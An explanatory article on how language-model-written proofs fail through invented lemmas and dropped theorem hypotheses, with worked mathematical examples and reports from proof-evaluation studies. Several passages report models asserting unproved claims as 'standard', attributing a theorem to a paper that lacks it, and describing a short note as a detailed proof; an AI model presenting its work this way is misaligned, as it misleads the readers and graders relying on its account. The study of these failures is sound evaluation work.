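# Invented lemmas and dropped theorem hypotheses in proofs written by language models

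## What a proof step needs in order to count

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write mathematical proofs at university level. Many of these proofs read well throughout but fail at a single step. Two faults of this sort are easy to overlook. An *invented lemma* is a nontrivial auxiliary claim, true or false, that a proof relies on without proving it or citing a source. A *dropped hypothesis* is a condition of a real theorem that the proof neither checks nor mentions when it applies the theorem.

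### Theorems and their conditions

A proof is a chain of deductions from axioms, definitions and known results to the statement being proved. Mathematicians often use the word only for a correct chain. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, follow that usage and call a chain that may or may not be correct an "argument". Researchers who test language models use "proof" more loosely and speak of valid and invalid proofs.

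A theorem is a statement that somebody has proved. A lemma is logically the same thing, but it is proved as a step toward a larger result.

Most theorems have the form "if H₁, H₂, …, Hₖ, then C". The H's are the hypotheses, the conditions that must all hold before an author can use the theorem to conclude C. If one is missing, the theorem does not establish C. C may still be true, but the author has to give another reason for it.

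The conditions a proof step needs often come from much earlier in the text. *e-Proofs*, by Alcock and Wilkinson, analyzes a textbook proof of Rolle's theorem. The theorem is that an unbroken curve with a slope at every point between its ends has zero slope somewhere between them if it finishes at the height where it began. The proof cites the Interior Extremum Theorem without stating it. That theorem requires a function that is differentiable (has a slope) on the interval and reaches a maximum or minimum strictly inside it. Differentiability comes from line 1 of the proof, and the interior maximum or minimum from line 7. The maximum or minimum must be strictly inside the interval because the slope at an endpoint need not be zero. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, the function f(x) = x reaches its maximum at the endpoint 1, where its slope is 1.

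A theorem's hypotheses are easy to drop because the calculation often looks the same without them. A University of Toronto problem sheet gives the example of a sequence with aₙ₊₁ = 1 − aₙ. If its limit is called L, taking limits on both sides gives L = 1 − L, so L = 1/2. But if the sequence starts at 0, it alternates between 0 and 1 and has no limit. The rule for the limit of a difference requires the separate limits to exist, and the calculation assumed this without checking. The same sheet then sets a sequence with a₁ = 1 and aₙ₊₁ = √(2 + aₙ), where students first prove that the terms stay between 0 and 2 and keep increasing. An increasing sequence that is bounded above has a limit, so students can now justify taking limits on both sides, which gives L = √(2 + L) and therefore L = 2.

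### The rule behind the line

Each line of a proof rests on earlier lines and on a general rule, called the *warrant*, that justifies the step. Stephen Toulmin proposed the term in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) recounts that he replaced premises and conclusions with a longer list of parts, including data, claim and warrant. In mathematics the warrant is usually a theorem, a definition or a rule of algebra. Authors leave out the warrant more often than any other part, and *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) points out that the reader then has to infer it.

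Alcock and Wilkinson give a small example from a standard proof that a certain square root is irrational. The proof goes from "5 divides m²" to "5 divides m". The unstated warrant is Euclid's lemma: if a prime number divides a product, it divides one of the factors. The lemma requires the number to be prime. The same step fails with 4 in place of 5, since 4 divides 2² but not 2.

A missing warrant can hide a bad step even when every line is true. Consider:

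1. The sequence √n is increasing.
2. Therefore √n tends to infinity.

Both lines are correct, but line 2 does not follow from line 1 alone. That step would require every increasing sequence to tend to infinity, which is false. The sequence 1 − 1/n increases (0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …) but never exceeds 1. The correct theorem, which the Toronto sheet sets as an exercise, is that a sequence tends to infinity if it is increasing *and* unbounded above. For √n, the missing condition takes one line to prove, because √n exceeds any number M > 0 as soon as n exceeds M².

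This fault could be a dropped hypothesis or an invented lemma. The step may rely on a real theorem with the word "unbounded" left out, or on a made-up rule about increasing sequences. When a line names no theorem, the two faults can look exactly alike, and a reader can tell them apart only after asking what was supposed to justify the line.

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock describe three things a reader must do to check a line of a proof: notice that it needs a warrant, work out which warrant the author intended, and judge whether that warrant is valid. Knowing that the line is true doesn't help with any of these tasks.

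### Omissions, gaps and errors

A proof can leave out warrants without being faulty. Nearly all published mathematics does so, because a complete derivation would be too long to write or read. Feit and Thompson's proof of the odd order theorem (1963) filled 255 pages, and the computer-checked version by Gonthier and colleagues has more than 150,000 lines. Some omissions go beyond routine algebra. Weber quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who learned as a graduate student that people in any field use certain theorems and techniques without proof, including some that have no written source. Thurston was suspicious at first, but when he asked, people could give him explanations and proofs or send him to somebody who could.

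In *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that authors often leave gaps in proofs on purpose, and that refereeing limits certain kinds of gaps.

Philosophers have not settled how much a proof step can omit before it leaves a gap. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, considers three definitions of a gap based on formal derivation, in which every move follows an explicit logical rule. If a gap is any step without a written-out derivation, almost every ordinary proof is full of gaps that no mathematician would recognise. If it is a step for which no derivation *could* be given, a one-line "proof" of the prime number theorem that jumps from the axioms to the conclusion has no gap, since a derivation exists. The third definition, a step that nobody can *routinely*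 turn into a derivation, sounds right, but the meaning of "routinely" is unclear. Hamami observes that the conversion is almost never routine in practice. Tanswell (2024), in *Mathematical Rigour and Informal Proof*, argues for keeping several models of informal proof side by side.

The philosopher Don Fallis's classification of gaps, which Hamami quotes, is more useful here. It distinguishes three kinds, any of which may appear on the page as the word "clearly". A gap is *enthymematic* when the author has a proof in mind but does not write all of it down, *untraversed* when the author never checked directly that each step follows, and *inferential* when the sequence of statements the author has in mind is not a proof.

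Fallis defines his gaps by what the mathematician has in mind. That works for a colleague who can answer questions, as Thurston's could, but it works badly for a language model. If a user asks the model for the missing steps, the reply is newly generated text that may be no more reliable than the line it should support. For machine-written proofs it is safer to go by the text alone. A *gap* is then a missing justification, whether or not anybody can fill it. It is a legitimate omission if the intended reader can fill it at once from common knowledge, and an error if nobody can fill it because the rule behind the step is false. Proof-writing notes from Stanford University warn students about such errors with the example of a sequence of differentiable functions that converges at every point. It looks obvious that the limit is differentiable too, but it need not be.

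A step in a proof is *load-bearing* if the conclusion no longer follows without it. An unproved remark is a minor flaw if no later line uses it, but it can invalidate the whole argument if it is load-bearing. Mathematicians make a similar distinction when they disagree about a proof. According to Selden and Selden, they go through it together and either agree on an expanded version or find a mistake that cannot be fixed. Along the way, they may correct small slips that both sides regard as harmless.

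Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, instructed the experts who marked 888 proofs by language models to distinguish fatal errors from recoverable ones. A *fatal* error invalidates the whole argument, while a *recoverable* error is local and can be fixed with a minor correction or some additional justification. The experts had to read each proof to the end, because model-written proofs often contain minor slips before the fatal error, and a marker who stops at the first mistake may record a slip instead.

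By this standard, the leap about √n is recoverable because one more line would justify it, but using a convergence test backwards usually is not. Markers at the University of Toronto (2021) gave no marks to students who argued that an infinite sum converges because its terms shrink to zero. A counterexample is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, whose terms shrink to zero even though the sum grows without limit.

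### How a language model writes a proof, and who judges it

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities computed from everything written so far. Current models typically generate a long stretch of working before the answer. They produce proofs the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process looks up a theorem or tests its conditions unless somebody has connected the model to a tool that does. Because each draw involves chance, Kong and colleagues collected four independent proofs of each problem from every model and averaged the scores.

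Language models normally write *informal proofs*, which are in ordinary mathematical prose and are judged by readers. A *formal proof* is written in a language that lets a computer program check every step. Most formal work on model-written proofs uses Lean, where a proof can use a theorem's conclusion only after proving each of the theorem's hypotheses. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose to study informal proofs in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*. They argue that models learn mostly from natural language, so success at writing Lean does not measure how well a model reasons in prose.

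An informal proof therefore needs a judge. Human experts are the standard, but they are slow and scarce, so researchers also use a *verifier*, a language model that decides whether an informal proof is correct. Guo and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the verifier and had it sort the mistakes into ten named types. One type, "Hidden Assumption", covers applying theorems or operations without first establishing or stating their hypotheses, which is very nearly the same as dropping a hypothesis. Invented lemmas have no type of their own. A claim that rests on the word "obvious" would count as a "Vague Argument".

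Verifiers can reject valid proofs or accept invalid ones. Guo and colleagues examined the cases where Gemini and the human markers disagreed and found Gemini too strict. It would call a proof incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even when the theorem was used correctly. Accepting invalid proofs lowers a verifier's *true negative rate*, the share of invalid proofs it rejects. A verifier that accepted everything would be right about every valid proof but have a true negative rate of zero. A verifier can also reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason, so Kong and colleagues used another model to compare each verifier's explanation with the experts'.

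### A short proof with both faults

The following argument looks like a textbook exercise. The claim is that if m and n are positive whole numbers and neither is a perfect square, then √m + √n is irrational, meaning it cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers.

1. Suppose √m = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor above 1. Then a² = mb², so m divides a².
2. By Euclid's lemma, m divides a. *(Dropped hypothesis)*
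3. Write a = mc. Then b² = mc², so m divides b in the same way, which contradicts line 1. Hence √m is irrational, and likewise √n.
4. The sum of two positive irrational numbers is irrational. *(Invented lemma)*
5. Therefore √m + √n is irrational.

Line 2 uses Euclid's lemma, which requires m to be prime, but m is only known not to be a square. The lemma's conclusion fails for m = 12, which divides 6² = 36 but does not divide 6. The theorem is real and the proof names it correctly, so a reader who recognises the name may well read on without checking that m is prime.

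Line 4 has no stated source, so we need to check where the statement comes from and whether it holds for every pair of positive irrational numbers. It fails for √2 and 2 − √2, which are both positive and irrational but add up to 2, a rational number.

The proof depends on both steps, but the claim is true. Two lines of algebra can replace line 4. If r = √m + √n were a fraction, then squaring √m = r − √n and rearranging would give √n = (r² + n − m)/(2r), which is also a fraction, and line 3 rules that out. Line 2 needs a different idea. Since m is not a square, some prime p occurs an odd number of times in its factorisation. But p occurs an even number of times in a² and an odd number of times in mb², so the two cannot be equal. One marker might call this a minor correction, while another could fairly call it a new proof and mark line 2 as a fatal error.

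## Auxiliary claims asserted without proof

The invented lemma in the proof about √m + √n was false, but it would count as invented even if it were true, because the proof gave neither an argument nor a source for it. People who disagree about whether a claim is true can still agree that the author never proved it. To count as an invented lemma, the claim must also be nontrivial, which here means that the intended reader could not prove it at once.

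Truth and difficulty do affect how much damage the missing proof does. An unproved claim can be:

- *true and routine*, so that the intended reader can fill in the proof. This is a legitimate omission and, strictly speaking, not an invented lemma;
- *true but hard*, so that the missing proof would take real work;
- *false*, so that no proof exists;
- *equivalent to the statement to be proved*, so that anybody who accepts the claim has already accepted the conclusion.

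### What referees do with each kind

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved but not published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had expert referees judge the AI-written proofs much as a journal would. The referees could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Some were unsure how to separate minor from major revisions, so the editors told them to ask for minor revisions to a proof with an error or a gap only if they would trust a mathematician from the field to fix the problem without anybody reviewing the fix.

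A routine omission passes this test easily. One referee found a step unclear in a proof about a variant of paper Möbius bands, but the step turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. The editors asked for minor revisions and complained mainly that the proof reproduced another mathematician's ideas without crediting him.

Claims that are probably true but hard to prove give referees more trouble. On a problem about matroids, structures that generalise linear independence, a system called ProofCouncil asserted as a known fact that a certain equation describes a "flag of valuated matroids". This fact is not in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but agreed that finding one would take substantial work. They debated whether to ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected the proof. ChatGPT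 5.5 Pro similarly did not prove the central technical lemmas in its proof about von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators. One referee wrote that the approach works but is "by no means obvious or routine". All three referees recommended major revisions because the overall strategy made sense.

Referees usually stop debating a proof once they find that a claim it relies on is false. In another problem, weights add up to 1, and each weight has its own coin that lands heads with probability p. The total of the weights whose coins land heads is p on average. The task was to find the values of p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. A system from the University of California, Los Angeles, based its proof on a comparison theorem. The three referees constructed an explicit counterexample to the theorem and all recommended rejection.

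ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also used an unproved comparison lemma on this problem. The referees did not refute the lemma, but they noted that even a slightly weaker version would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open. Both recommended rejection without needing to settle whether the lemma was false or just very hard to prove.

The clearest case of a claim equivalent to the problem came from geometry, where ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the result it had to prove, then deduced the result from it. It credited the theorem to a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such statement. All three referees noticed, and the editors rejected the proof. The prompt had required a complete proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement.

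Several of these unproved claims came with a citation. A reader can expose a made-up citation by looking it up, but an invented lemma comes with no source, so the reader has to prove or refute it. A referee who finds that a cited source doesn't contain the claim has to do the same, so the verdicts above are a fair guide to both cases.

### An example from linear algebra

Let T be a linear map from a finite-dimensional vector space to itself. An *eigenspace* of T consists of all vectors v with Tv = λv for one fixed number λ, the eigenvalue. T is *diagonalizable* if every vector in the space is a sum of vectors from T's eigenspaces. A subspace W is *invariant* if T sends every vector in W into W.

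Suppose that T is diagonalizable, with distinct eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₖ and eigenspaces E₁, …, Eₖ. If W is invariant, then W is the direct sum of its intersections with the eigenspaces. In other words, every vector in W splits in exactly one way into pieces from E₁, …, Eₖ, and each piece lies in W too. The proof is short:

1. Take any w in W. Since T is diagonalizable, w = v₁ + … + vₖ with each vᵢ in Eᵢ.
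2. Apply T − λ₂I, then T − λ₃I, and so on up to T − λₖI, where I is the map that leaves every vector alone. The map T − λⱼI sends vⱼ to 0 and multiplies v₁ by λ₁ − λⱼ.
3. Only v₁ survives, multiplied by (λ₁ − λ₂)…(λ₁ − λₖ). This number is not 0 because the eigenvalues are distinct.
4. The result still lies in W because W is invariant, so v₁ lies in W. The same argument works for the other pieces.
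5. The splitting is unique because eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are linearly independent.

Line 5 uses a fact without proof. This is legitimate because every first course on the subject covers the fact.

The result fails without invariance. Let T be diag(1,2), which sends (x, y) to (x, 2y). Its eigenspaces are the two coordinate axes. Let W be the line through the origin and (1,1). W is not invariant, because T sends (1,1) to (1,2), which is not in W. W meets each axis only at the origin, so the sum of the two intersections is just the origin, not W. The vector (1,1) still splits into (1,0) and (0,1), but neither lies in W.

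For any diagonalizable map, every vector is a sum of components in the eigenspaces, but a proof must show that the components of a vector in W also lie in W. A model may write "since W is invariant, it is the direct sum of its intersections with the eigenspaces" and go on to the next line. The claim is true and invariance is the right condition, but the model has omitted the proof that the components lie in W.

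How much the omission matters depends on the task. In a research paper about something else, the sentence is fine without proof. But suppose an exam asks students to prove that the restriction of T to W is diagonalizable. This is equivalent to the unproved claim that every vector in W is a sum of eigenvectors in W, so an examiner should give no credit for merely stating that claim.

### A false premise and a valid argument

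In the first round of the project, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026, *First Proof*) tried ten questions from their own research on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. Question 1, from Martin Hairer, was whether two probability measures are equivalent.

A probability measure assigns a probability to each set of possible outcomes. Two measures are *equivalent* if they assign probability zero to exactly the same sets. They are *mutually singular* if some set has probability 1 under one measure and probability 0 under the other. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, each tossed forever, define two measures on infinite sequences of heads and tails. Any finite run could come from either coin. But the share of heads tends to 1/2 with probability 1 for the fair coin and with probability 0 for the other, so the two measures are mutually singular.

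In Hairer's question, each outcome is a random field on a three-dimensional torus, which is a cube with opposite faces joined. The *Gaussian free field* is a measure on such fields that corresponds to a quantum theory of particles that do not interact. The Φ⁴₃ measure (read "phi-four-three") corresponds to the simplest three-dimensional theory in which they do. Hairer asked whether the Φ⁴₃ measure remains equivalent to the original after the same smooth function ψ, not identically zero, is added to every field. It does not, and the two measures are mutually singular.

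Hairer saw the models reach the opposite answer by assuming that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the Gaussian free field.
2. The free field shifted by a smooth function is equivalent to the unshifted free field.
3. Therefore the shifted Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the original.

Line 2 is correct by the Cameron–Martin theorem, which determines the shifts that turn a Gaussian measure into an equivalent one. For the free field, these are the square-integrable functions with square-integrable gradients. A smooth function on the torus qualifies because both it and its gradient are bounded.

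The step to line 3 is also valid. Shifting is one-to-one on fields, so two measures with the same sets of probability zero still share those sets after both are shifted. By line 1, the shifted Φ⁴₃ measure is therefore equivalent to the shifted free field. The shifted free field is equivalent to the unshifted one by line 2, and the unshifted one is equivalent to the original Φ⁴₃ measure by line 1. Because the only error is line 1, the model, as Hairer put it, "correctly deduces" an incorrect claim.

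The same route appears in *A First Proof Sprint* (Corneli, 2026), a record of AI agents attempting all ten questions under human supervision. In their draft for Question 1, the agents discuss the relation to the free field, then the Cameron–Martin theorem and the shifted measure, and argue for equivalence. Corneli lists the problem as mathematically closed and its validation as complete.

Line 1 is true in two dimensions. *The work of Hugo Duminil-Copin* (2022) states that the two-dimensional version of the measure is equivalent to the free field, as do Hairer's notes on Question 1. In three dimensions the two measures are mutually singular. *The Φ⁴₃ measure via Girsanov's theorem* (2020) proves this by constructing a set of fields that has probability 1 under the free field and probability 0 under Φ⁴₃. Hairer, Kusuoka and Nagoji (2024), in *Singularity of solutions to singular SPDEs*, reach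 the same result by a different method. Hairer traces the difference between two and three dimensions to a 1968 paper by Glimm.

The invented lemma is a theorem with its condition on dimension removed. If the model had named the theorem, a grader could just as well have called the error a dropped hypothesis.

Finding the false premise does not settle Hairer's question, because an argument with a false premise can still have a true conclusion. Hairer explains that the dimension can, in a sense, vary continuously. Equivalence with the free field breaks down at dimension 8/3, but the borderline for surviving a smooth shift is dimension 3. Between those values, line 1 is false and line 3 is true. Dimension 3 is exactly on the borderline, so Hairer and his coauthor Jacopo Peroni needed a separate proof for that case.

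Their proof uses a quantity that distinguishes the two measures, much as the share of heads does in the coin example. To compute it, they keep only the part of the field with frequencies up to N, take a corrected version of its cube, average that against ψ, and divide by (log N)^γ for a fixed γ between 1/2 and 1. For a field from the Φ⁴₃ measure, the result tends to 0 with probability 1 as N grows. Adding ψ to the field adds a term to the result that grows at least as fast as a multiple of (log N)^(1−γ), so the result no longer tends to 0. The set of fields for which it does tend to 0 therefore has probability 1 under the original measure and 0 under the shifted one.

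### Premise smuggling and the circular case

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, call this fault *premise smuggling*: asserting a nontrivial claim without proof or citation, typically phrased as if it were background knowledge. Their main example is Question 1. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a less capable model than the ones Hairer and his colleagues tested, write its own proofs. In one, it asserted the false equivalence and added, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." Their term is somewhat broader than "invented lemma", since in their audit of eight proofs they also count real theorems used in the wrong setting.

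One of the audited proofs is circular. It answers Question 2, by Paul Nelson, about an integral that depends on two functions from number theory, W and V, and on a complex number s. Nelson asked whether a single W, chosen before V, can work for a whole family of cases, and the answer is yes. W works if, in each case, some V makes the integral finite and nonzero for every s.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no. It stated as a "fundamental result" that a related L-function becomes infinite at certain values of s, and concluded that the integral could not always be finite. That conclusion holds only if no choice of W and V cancels the infinite values, and Nelson had asked whether such a choice exists.

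A much simpler question shows why the reasoning is circular. Is there a polynomial P for which P(x)/(x − 1) stays finite and nonzero as x approaches any number? P(x) = x − 1 works, because it cancels the denominator and leaves the constant 1. Someone who answers "no" because 1/(x − 1) becomes infinite near x = 1 has assumed that nothing can cancel the denominator, which is the same as assuming the answer. Nelson similarly finds functions for which the integral has the same nonzero value for every s.

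The model's assumption was therefore circular, because it was equivalent to the model's wrong answer, and false, because it contradicts the theorem Nelson proved. A claim equivalent to the statement to be proved is true exactly when that statement is, so a referee who finds one still doesn't know whether the result holds.

ChatGPT 5.2 Pro got further with Question 2 in the tests by Abouzaid and colleagues. It found a suitable W and reduced the problem to finding a V for which a simpler integral is not zero, which Nelson calls the key point. At that step it relied on a "standard Howe-vector existence result" about which matrices V is nonzero on. Nelson points out that this result never holds. It contradicts the fact that multiplying a matrix by a nonzero scalar multiplies the value of V by some nonzero number, which means V cannot be nonzero at the original matrix and zero at the multiple.

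### When "it is well known that" is honest

Mathematicians often write "it is well known that" honestly. The phrase is justified when the statement is true under the conditions at hand and the intended readers know a proof or where to find one. A proof should not use it for the claim it is supposed to establish, no matter how many experts believe that claim.

The false "fundamental result" ruins the argument in the Gemini 2.5 Flash proof, but the same proof also uses "well-known" for an elementary fact. Smooth functions on the torus belong to the space of allowed shifts in the Cameron–Martin theorem, and a reader can check this in one line.

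Sometimes a model calls a result "standard" when it is correct but not well known. In a combinatorics proof in the second batch, ProofCouncil used the word for some results from recent papers. It listed those papers in the bibliography but did not cite them where it used the results. Both referees asked for minor revisions. A proof about matroids by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro appealed to standard arguments at its most important step. The referees found this insufficient and agreed that the proof should be rejected.

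A word like "clearly" in a proof doesn't reliably show that a step is easy. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building an open-source system for writing proofs, reports that current models often recognise what they need to prove at the hardest point, but write "clearly" or "it is straightforward to verify" instead of proving it. The same models explain elementary lemmas in great detail. A reader who takes detail as a sign of care may therefore trust a proof that skips its hardest step.

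If a reader challenges the phrase, the writer should be able to state the claim exactly, with all its conditions, show that those conditions hold in the case at hand, and give a proof or name a source that contains one. A source that only announces the result is not enough. In another attempt at Question 1, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro quoted a note on Hairer's homepage and described it as containing a detailed proof. The note has only a very short sketch, and Hairer writes that relying on such a note is not accepted in the mathematical literature.

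The same challenge would have exposed the false premise about the Φ⁴₃ measure. To defend the premise, the writer would have had to look up the theorem and state it in full, including the words "in two dimensions", whereas Hairer's question is about three dimensions.

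## Theorems applied without their conditions: exchanging limits

Dropped hypotheses come in three degrees:

- *The condition holds, but the author did not check it.*
- *The condition fails, but the conclusion is true anyway.*
- *The condition fails, and the conclusion is false.*

The line "m divides a², so m divides a by Euclid's lemma" from the proof about √m + √n can show all three cases. If m = 5, m is prime, so the lemma's condition holds. If m = 6, the condition fails, but the conclusion is still true because the primes 2 and 3 each divide a² and therefore a. If m = 12, the condition fails and the conclusion is false for a = 6, since 12 divides 36 but not 6.

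With m = 5, the line has a gap, which the author can fill by noting that 5 is prime. With m = 6 or m = 12, the line is an error because Euclid's lemma doesn't apply. A different argument can repair the case m = 6, but no argument can prove the line for m = 12, so that error is fatal if the proof depends on the line and can't be reworked to avoid it.

The line is the same in all three cases, and here the reader only has to look up m to check the condition. In analysis, a condition often depends on how a whole sequence of functions behaves, and checking it can take a page of estimates.

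Kong and colleagues use a single category, "Theorem Misapplication", for applying a theorem "without verifying its prerequisites or while violating them". But their marking rules list an invalid use of a theorem as a fatal error and a small omitted justification as recoverable, so an expert had to work out whether the theorem's conditions held before choosing a mark.

Sometimes an expert cannot determine whether a step is justified. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) studied reviews of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. Their categories depend on what a reviewer has established. A violated hypothesis is a confirmed error, while a necessary step without enough justification to check is an unresolved gap. A missing derivation is only an omission in the exposition if a reader can supply it without changing the claim. They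 use "verification incomplete" when nobody has checked deeply enough to judge.

### Dominated convergence

Many proofs need the limit of the integrals of f₁, f₂, f₃, … and compute the integral of the limit function f instead. An integral is itself defined by a limiting process, so this changes the order of two limits, and the order can matter. The usual warrant for the exchange is the *dominated convergence theorem*, which has four conditions:

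1. Each fₙ is measurable, a technical condition that practically every function with an explicit formula meets.
2. fₙ(x) tends to f(x) for almost every x, meaning every x outside a set of length zero.
3. A single function g satisfies |fₙ(x)| ≤ g(x) for every n and almost every x. Such a g *dominates* the sequence.
4. The integral of g is finite.

If all four conditions hold, f has a finite integral, and the integrals of the fₙ converge to the integral of f. The same g has to work for every n, so checking that each fₙ has a finite integral is not enough.

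Let fₙ equal n on the interval (0, 1/n) and 0 elsewhere. Its graph is a rectangle of height n and width 1/n, so its integral is 1 for every n. But for any fixed x above 0, fₙ(x) is 0 once n reaches 1/x. The limit function is therefore 0 everywhere, so its integral is 0. Exchanging the limit and the integral would give 1 = 0.

Conditions 1 and 2 hold, since each fₙ is a simple step function and the sequence converges at every x. The smallest g that could meet the other two conditions is, at each x, the largest of the values f₁(x), f₂(x), and so on. If x lies between 1/(k+1) and 1/k, then f₁(x) = 1, f₂(x) = 2, up to fₖ(x) = k, and all later values are 0, so g(x) = k. This is finite at every x, so condition 3 holds.

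The interval from 1/(k+1) to 1/k has length 1/(k(k+1)), so it contributes k × 1/(k(k+1)) = 1/(k+1) to the integral of g. The total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. Every other dominating function is at least as large as g, so none has a finite integral and condition 4 fails.

A small change makes the exchange correct, though the theorem still does not apply. Let hₙ equal n between 1/(n+1) and 1/n, and 0 elsewhere. The smallest dominating function is still g, whose integral is infinite. But the integral of hₙ is 1/(n+1), which tends to 0, so the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit.

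| Functions on (0, 1) | Integral of the smallest dominating function | Limit of the integrals | Integral of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| xⁿ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| n between 1/(n+1) and 1/n, otherwise 0 | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| n between 0 and 1/n, otherwise 0 | infinite | 1 | 0 |

A proof could say "taking the limit inside the integral" for any of these rows. A reader who finds that no integrable g exists has shown only that the theorem doesn't apply. The reader still has to compute both sides to learn whether the exchange is false.

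The same example works for expectations, which are also integrals. If x is a random number between 0 and 1, and game n pays n dollars when x is below 1/n, then each game has an expected payoff of one dollar. But for any x, only finitely many of the games pay anything.

### Uniform convergence and the size of the domain

Another common justification for the exchange is *uniform convergence*, which means that the largest distance between fₙ(x) and f(x) over all x tends to 0. The integrals of fₙ and f over an interval of length L differ by at most L times that distance, so if L is finite, the difference tends to 0 and the exchange is correct. The rectangles of height n do not converge uniformly, because their largest distance from 0 is n.

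On the half-line from 0 to infinity, the interval has no finite length L, so the argument fails. Let fₙ equal 1/n on [0, n] and 0 beyond. The largest value of fₙ is 1/n, so fₙ converges uniformly to 0, but every fₙ has integral n · (1/n) = 1, while the limit has integral 0. The dominated convergence theorem does not apply either, because any dominating function must be at least 1/k between k − 1 and k, so its integral is at least 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

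*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) and *Discover and Prove* (2026) both include a verifier prompt for grading olympiad solutions. In both, the sample finding is that a solution exchanges a limit and an integral "without providing justification, such as proving uniform convergence". Guo and colleagues use nearly the same example to define a hidden assumption. Uniform convergence justifies the exchange on a bounded interval, but on the half-line a model could prove uniform convergence correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

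Both prompts also label the unjustified exchange a "Justification Gap" rather than a "Critical Error", their term for a step that breaks the logic of the proof. "Justification Gap" is the right label for xⁿ but not for the rectangles of height n, where the exchange equates 1 with 0. The solution fails in either case, because *Discover and Prove* tells the grader to accept only solutions with every step rigorously justified. But an author who reads "gap" may look for a justification that doesn't exist.

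### Derivatives

Uniform convergence is not enough to exchange a limit with a derivative, even on a bounded interval. Let fₙ(x) = sin(n²x)/n. Since |fₙ(x)| ≤ 1/n, these functions converge uniformly to 0, and the limit has slope 0 everywhere. But the derivative of fₙ is n·cos(n²x), which equals n at x = 0. For n = 100, the curve stays within 0.01 of the axis but has slope 100 at the origin. As n increases, the slopes there grow without bound instead of converging to 0.

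A uniform limit of differentiable functions may not be differentiable. For example, the functions √(x² + 1/n²) are smooth and stay within 1/n of |x|, which has a corner at 0. The standard theorem therefore requires that the derivatives converge uniformly on a bounded interval and that the functions themselves converge at at least one point of it. The limit is then differentiable, and its derivative is the limit of the derivatives.

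Exchanging a derivative with an integral also requires a condition. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) contains a counterexample from statistics, checked in Lean. A random number spread evenly between 0 and θ has probability density 1/θ on that interval. The density integrates to 1 for every θ, so the derivative of the integral with respect to θ is 0. Differentiating first gives −1/θ², which integrates to −1/θ instead of 0.

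The missing 1/2 comes from the moving endpoint. When θ grows from 2 to 2 + h, the density on the strip between 2 and 2 + h jumps from 0 to 1/(2 + h). The difference quotient divides this jump by h, which produces a spike of width h and height 1/(h(2 + h)). Its area is 1/(2 + h), which tends to 1/2 as h shrinks. At every fixed x the spike's value eventually becomes 0, as with the rectangles of height n, and no function with a finite integral dominates all the spikes.

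Statisticians use this exchange to show that the *score*, the derivative of the log density with respect to θ, has mean 0. In this example the score is −1/θ at every x below θ, so its mean is −1/θ.

### Two infinite sums

Adding up an infinite table of numbers row by row can give a different total from adding it up column by column. Put 1 in each diagonal position, −1 immediately to its right, and 0 everywhere else:

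| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | … | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | … | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | … | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Column sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | |

The row sums add up to 0 and the column sums add up to 1. Over the first N rows, the column sums are 1 in column 1, −1 in column N + 1, and 0 elsewhere. As N grows, the −1 moves right past every column, so the column sums over all rows do not include it.

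By the theorems of Fubini and Tonelli, the two totals agree if no entry is negative, or if the absolute values of all entries have a finite sum. This table has negative entries, and the absolute values in each row add up to 2, so their sum over the whole table is infinite.

### Exchanges in proofs written by models

Guo and colleagues give an example from the January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. For a small positive number s, the equation cos x = sx has finitely many positive solutions X₁ < X₂ < …, and their number grows as s shrinks. The model had to prove that 1/(X₁X₂) + 1/(X₂X₃) + … tends to 2/π² as s tends to 0. It replaced each Xₖ by its limit, (2k − 1)π/2, and summed the resulting infinite series, which does equal 2/π². The verifier flagged the exchange of limit and sum as unjustified.

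The exchange is valid, though the objection is fair, because the replacement is poor for the last few solutions. There the line sx is almost at height 1, so the solutions lie near a peak of the cosine, about π/2 away from the values the model used. Dominated convergence also works for sums, provided that each term has a bound that does not depend on s and that these bounds have a finite sum. For k ≥ 2, Xₖ is greater than (k − 3/2)π, so the kth term is less than 1/((k − 3/2)(k − 1/2)π²). These bounds add up to 2/π², and the first term is below 1 once s is below 1/2. The condition therefore held, but the model had not checked it, so the fault is a recoverable gap.

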